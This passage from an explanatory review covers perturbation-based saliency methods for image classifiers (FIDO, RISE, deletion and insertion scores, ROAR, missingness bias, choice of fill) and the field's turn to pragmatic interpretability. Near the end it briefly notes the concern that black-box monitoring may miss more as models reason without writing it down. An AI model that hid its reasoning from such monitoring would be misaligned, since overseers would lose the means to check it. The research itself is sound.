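Chang and colleagues filled the hidden parts of the image with plausible content from a generative model instead of blur or grey. They wanted to know how the classifier would react if those parts had held something else, not how it reacts to a damaged photograph. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being hidden, draws many masks from these probabilities and has the generative model complete each masked image. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities, and their final values form the saliency map. Averaging over completions approximates the expected output that Lundberg and Lee wanted for Shapley values. FIDO takes about a minute per image and, like the other optimised masks, needs access to the classifier's gradients.

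In a test on 1,533 photographs, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels with generated content in the order given by each map. FIDO's maps lowered the score by a given amount with fewer pixels replaced than maps made with blur or noise. The best map had an advantage because the same generative model produced both it and the test images, but maps made with two simpler completion methods also beat those made with blur or noise. The best generative model did worse than blur at drawing a box around the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0% against 51.6%. This fits the pattern in the pointing game, where a small decisive region is a poor guide to the object's outline.

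A generative model can also put back what the mask removed. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, combined LIME with a more recent generative model and found that the model redrew three rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence then dropped sharply. On 100 photographs, their version located informative regions somewhat better than ordinary LIME, but its rankings of the superpixels were slightly less stable from run to run. Each explanation also took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

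Generated fills are especially useful when the region is already known. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the seals in 44 drone photographs with ice or water. Their detector then found no seals in 36 of them.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that an image may look realistic to people but still be unlike the training data. They keep the simple fills and multiply each recorded probability by an estimate of how typical the altered image is, so that atypical images get less weight.

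### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dropped the optimiser altogether. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and gives each pixel the average probability over the copies in which it was visible. It needs no gradients, so it is model-agnostic in the strict sense, and unlike LIME it needs no superpixels. With N masks M₁ to M_N, the score of pixel p is

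S(p) = [ 1 / (N × E[M]) ] × Σ f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p)

where E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. Multiplying the image by the mask dims the hidden pixels towards zero.

Switching pixels on and off independently would produce speckled images that might trigger artifacts, and there would be far too many combinations to sample. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
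2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, interpolating between cells so that the edges are soft.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.

The random position varies where the cell borders fall. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two widely used convolutional networks.

In the photograph with two dogs, suppose each region is visible half the time, independently of the others. A and B each score 0.9, because the probability is 0.9 whenever at least one of them is visible and 0.1 when neither is. A patch of empty wall has no effect on the classifier, but at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the masks that show the patch, so it scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7.

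A high RISE score therefore does not show that a region matters. Only the differences between scores within the map are informative, and here the dogs' scores are only 0.2 above the wall's. Covert and colleagues attribute this to RISE ignoring the cases in which a region is hidden. Subtracting the average probability in those cases, as LIME in effect does when all masks count equally, would lower A's score to 0.4 and the wall's to zero.

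The maps can still help find mistakes. For a photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also predicted "cow", and the RISE map for that class highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

The main drawbacks of RISE are noise and slowness. Even 8,000 masks are a tiny sample of the 2^49 possible grids, so irrelevant background can score high by chance. Petsiuk and colleagues show several such maps and note that the problem is worse when objects vary in size. When Qi and colleagues timed the methods on ResNet50 with a single graphics card, RISE took 62 seconds per image, Fong and Vedaldi's mask took 17 and Grad-CAM took less than one.

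In the pointing game, RISE beat all the white-box methods in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on VGG16, but not on ResNet50. There it scored 88.94% on VOC, an easier collection of photographs than COCO, against 90.60% for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. On COCO it scored 55.58%, against 58.4% for CAM. Fong and colleagues later ran the game again with their own implementations and included extremal perturbations:

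| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |

Extremal perturbations did slightly better than RISE in all four columns, but Grad-CAM, which is much faster, beat both in three of them. However, the game measures agreement with human annotations, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that this may penalize a correct explanation. If a classifier recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map should highlight the road, which would count as a miss.

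### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that need no human annotations. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Pixels are removed by setting them to a constant value, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the corresponding area when the original pixels are restored to a heavily blurred image in the same order. A higher score is better because a good map makes the probability rise early.

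Suppose each of the two dogs fills a tenth of the photograph, and the classifier recognizes a dog until its last pixel is deleted or, during insertion, only once all its pixels are back. A map that ranks one dog first and the other second has a deletion score of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, because the probability stays at 0.9 until both dogs are gone, then falls to 0.1. Its insertion score is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because the probability rises to 0.9 once the first dog is back. A map that ranks the dogs last would score 0.90 for deletion and 0.18 for insertion.

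The different fills are deliberate. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions hardly lowers the probability, because a good classifier can infer the lost detail from the surroundings. Restoring pixels on a plain canvas can add misleading evidence, since an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon.

These are their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
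|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

RISE has the best results on both scores, by margins much larger than its variation between runs, which was about 0.0005. It also came first on VGG16, though its lead over LIME in deletion was only 0.0034. But on ResNet50, RISE ran the classifier 8,000 times per image, compared with 1,000 times for LIME and about 440 for the sliding window, a 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8. Some of RISE's advantage may come from the extra computation.

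The deletion and insertion scores also test maps by masking pixels. This gives RISE an advantage, because it makes its maps by recording how the classifier reacts to darkened regions. Optimised masks have an even bigger advantage in deletion, because they are optimised to produce a low class score after removal. Qi and colleagues compared the two methods on ResNet50, using a strong blur as the fill for both scores. Fong and Vedaldi's mask had a far better deletion score than RISE (0.0468 against 0.1196) but a worse insertion score (0.4962 against 0.5637).

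Artifacts can produce the same split, because a pattern that confuses the classifier lowers the probability even if it contains no evidence for the class. Qi and colleagues saw this in their own optimised masks on VGG19, a network similar to VGG16. Without the penalty on roughness, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308, while the insertion score fell from 0.5246 to 0.3712.

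## Tests of faithfulness and the methods' later place in interpretability

A map's deletion score is better when removing the pixels it ranks as important lowers the class probability. But a deletion curve cannot show whether the probability fell because those pixels held evidence for the class or because the altered image was out of distribution, so unlike the training photographs that the classifier's output means little.

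Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the confound can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for classification. The original network's accuracy fell mostly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. Without retraining, even a random map would therefore appear to have identified important pixels.

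### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
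5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly as pixels are removed in the order it gives. For comparison, pixels were also removed in random order and in the order given by a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random order at every level. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, also did worse than random order. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave far better results than random order.

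Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or RISE, so these results are not direct evidence about either method. Computing time is a serious obstacle to testing them, because ROAR needs a map for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At the 62 seconds per image that Qi and colleagues measured for RISE, producing the maps would take about two and a half years on one graphics card.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one the maps explain. Suppose a classifier recognizes a breed only by the dog's face, and a map correctly highlights the face. Once ROAR removes the faces from the training images, a new network can learn to use the coat and paws instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the correct map scores poorly.

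Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pixels can hide a map's merits, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original model. In a test on artificial data where only 4 of 16 features carried information, they removed the uninformative features first. Accuracy soon fell when the model was not retrained, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

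### Blurring a map improves its result

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that even a fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. They blur a finished saliency map without using the classifier again. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, this cannot add information about the classifier. If blurring regularly improves a map's result, the benchmark rewards something other than faithfulness.

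They tried Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby. The test covered nine kinds of map, three image collections and three removal levels, or 81 comparisons for each manipulation. They also tested ROAD, a later benchmark meant to reduce such confounds, including clues about the class from the shape of the removed area.

| Benchmark | Improved by Gaussian blur | Improved by max-pooling |
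|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The counts show only the direction of each change, and some of the changes were small. But the shape of the removed region can have a strong effect. After Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy, but they reached only 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

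Their proof that ROAR can give a high score to an uninformative map uses a two-pixel image whose label is the value of the first pixel. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect result, because removing that pixel leaves no information about the label. It would get the same result even if the classifier being explained used only the second pixel. ROAR thus measures which pixels contain information about the label, and these may not be the pixels a particular classifier uses.

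This bias probably favours perturbation methods. LIME, RISE and extremal perturbations highlight connected regions, so they would tend to beat speckled gradient maps on ROAR whether or not they were more faithful. The bias may also explain part of the success of the squared and variance maps, which Hooker and colleagues observed to remove whole objects.

### Missingness bias

The same confound can distort the maps themselves, because LIME, SHAP and RISE compute their scores from a classifier's outputs on partly hidden images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied these outputs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, hiding patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They use "missingness bias" for errors that arise because the hidden area itself, and not only the loss of its content, affects the model's output.

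ResNet50 classified a photograph of a flatworm with some patches blacked out as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Across the whole image set, hiding half of each image shifted the predictions towards a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares somewhat resemble. With a quarter of the image hidden, ResNet50's predictions were already mostly unrelated to its original ones. LIME's default sampling hides about half of the superpixels, so most of its altered images have more than a quarter hidden.

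Jain and colleagues then made LIME maps with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would. A user who switched from a grey fill to a black one could therefore get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

Another test was to hide the top-ranked regions and count how often the prediction changed. On ResNet50, hiding the regions LIME ranked highest for that network changed the prediction no more often than hiding random regions or those LIME ranked highest for another network. LIME's explanation may still have been informative, because the test blacks out patches of the image, and the effect of the black patches can obscure any difference between maps.

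One remedy is to train the classifier on images with missing patches. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with half the patches blacked out at random, its predictions became much more stable, and LIME's explanation of it beat the alternatives. However, the explanation applies to the newly trained network, so this remedy helps a developer who is willing to deploy that network but not someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

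The other remedy depends on the type of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It can process any set of tokens, so a user can drop a hidden region's tokens instead of filling the region in. A small vision transformer tested this way kept its original predictions much longer than ResNet50 did, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanation of the transformer also changed its predictions faster than the alternatives did, without any retraining.

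The transformer's LIME maps agreed perfectly across the eight colours only because dropping tokens leaves nothing to colour. The test of changed predictions is better evidence that token dropping helps. However, token dropping requires control over how the network processes the image, which the hospital with the rented classifier does not have.

### Choosing a fill, or avoiding one

Later work has not found a fill that is reliable in every case. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough to preserve a classifier's prediction, using three convolutional networks and 150 photographs from each of three datasets. They then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The best of four constant fills depended on both the network and the dataset.

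Their own method sets the network's internal responses to the hidden region to zero at successive layers, instead of using a fill, so that the region stops influencing later layers. On plain backgrounds, the resulting pixel sets preserved the network's answer more reliably than those found with most fills. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, even the sets chosen by the strictest standard preserved it only about 20% of the time. The method requires access to the network's internals and works only for convolutional networks. It also cannot cleanly separate hidden from visible content where a filter covers some of each.

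The fill can also decide whether a test detects any difference between a good map and a random one. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, computed deletion scores for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They compared three fills with attention masking, which blocks the hidden patches inside the transformer and so resembles token dropping. Lower scores are better:

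| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With a black fill, random order did almost as well as the two best methods, so the test could hardly distinguish a useful map from a useless one. With attention masking, random order did much worse than they did. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the fill, but the scores of the two best methods differ by much less than their uncertainty.

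In the table, filling with the darkest value in the scan separated the methods from random order almost as well as attention masking did. The "black" and "white" fills used far more extreme values, outside the range of brightness in the test scans. Avoiding such values may bring much of the benefit of attention masking when a user cannot access the model's internals. The study tested gradient and attention maps on a single classifier with an accuracy of 57%, so it does not show how well LIME or RISE would perform.

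All of these tests assume that the model was not built to deceive the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the builder of a biased model can make both methods produce explanations that hide its bias.

### Whether the maps help people

A faithful map may still be of little use to its reader. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps and human performance. Maps sometimes helped, but many experiments found no effect, and some found that maps made performance worse. The choice of saliency method mattered surprisingly little.

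The task mattered more. Maps helped more often when participants had to judge the classifier, for example by predicting its answer or deciding whether it was right, than when they had to classify the images themselves with its help. The benefit came mostly from cases where the classifier was wrong in the judging tasks, and from cases where the classifier was right in the classification tasks.

A likely reason is that someone looking for errors can treat a highlight in an odd place as a warning, while someone trying to name the object may simply follow it. Müller cites experiments in which people shown maps accepted wrong predictions uncritically.

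The review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics, so the pattern of benefits and failures it found is more informative than a count of them. It also found that automated scores, including those for faithfulness, typically don't match the results of experiments on people. A better fill could therefore make a map more accurate without making it more useful to people.

### From maps to the inside of the network

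Perturbation methods date from a time when researchers hoped that explaining individual predictions would make neural networks trustworthy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded part of the work on RISE through its explainable AI programme.

The basic limit of the maps, as Müller describes it, is that they show where a classifier finds its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. A map that highlights snow does not show whether the husky classifier responds to whiteness, smooth texture or the lack of grass. Further perturbations can test each possibility, but someone has to think of it first.

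Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by working out what the parts of a network compute. Song and colleagues call attribution methods, such as saliency maps, "foundational building blocks" of this work, including the search for circuits (groups of internal parts that carry out a task together). Their claim covers attribution in general, so it does not imply that circuit research grew out of LIME or RISE. Some techniques do overlap. In 2019, for example, Fong and colleagues masked the channels of an intermediate layer.

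Individual neurons have also become easier to interpret in some image models. InceptionV1, an older network, had a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, attributes this to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

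Altering the internals can also show something that hiding pixels cannot. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ask how far into a network one can still undo the effect of a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and on a matched copy without the cue.
2. At one layer, replace the internal activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy.
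3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the score of the originally predicted class.
4. Repeat the replacement separately at every other layer.

They express the result as a fraction of the cue's total effect:

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

The denominator is the difference in class score that occlusion measures, but computed with a carefully edited image instead of a grey square. Suppose the class score is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, withdrawability is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so the replacement removes nearly all of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, withdrawability is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

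Wang and Lu find that the cue's traces first spread beyond its original location while replacement at that location still works. Deeper in the network, replacement there stops working. An occlusion map can show that the water matters, but it doesn't show this change between layers. The procedure requires a known cue and a clean copy of the image without it. In an ordinary photograph, someone has to find the cue first, so Wang and Lu mainly use artificial benchmarks with backgrounds or objects that they can swap.

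By 2026, leading groups that study models' internals had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which tackles specific safety problems and measures progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team focuses on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring a model's internal activity. One motive is the concern that black-box checks, which use only a model's outputs and written reasoning, will miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

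### Perturbation search in 2026

Research on model-agnostic maps continues and now extends to language models that accept images. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses RISE as a baseline on ImageNet classifiers. The strongest earlier methods in its comparison reveal one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. For an image with 64 regions, a complete search takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model, and it can miss regions that matter only in combination.

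Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, searches for the best set of a fixed number of image regions. It draws many masks that each keep that number of regions, runs the model on the masked images and selects the masks with the highest scores. Regions in those masks are then more likely to appear in the next round. Like RISE, TRACE relies on random masks and needs only the model's outputs, but it uses earlier results to guide later masks.

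In tests on ImageNet, starting the step-by-step search from a set found this way improved the insertion and deletion results. As with earlier optimised masks, some improvement is to be expected, because the search maximises nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures.

In a separate test, Gu and colleagues took cases in which two models that answer questions about images had wrongly reported what a picture contained. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for one model and 96.00% for the other.
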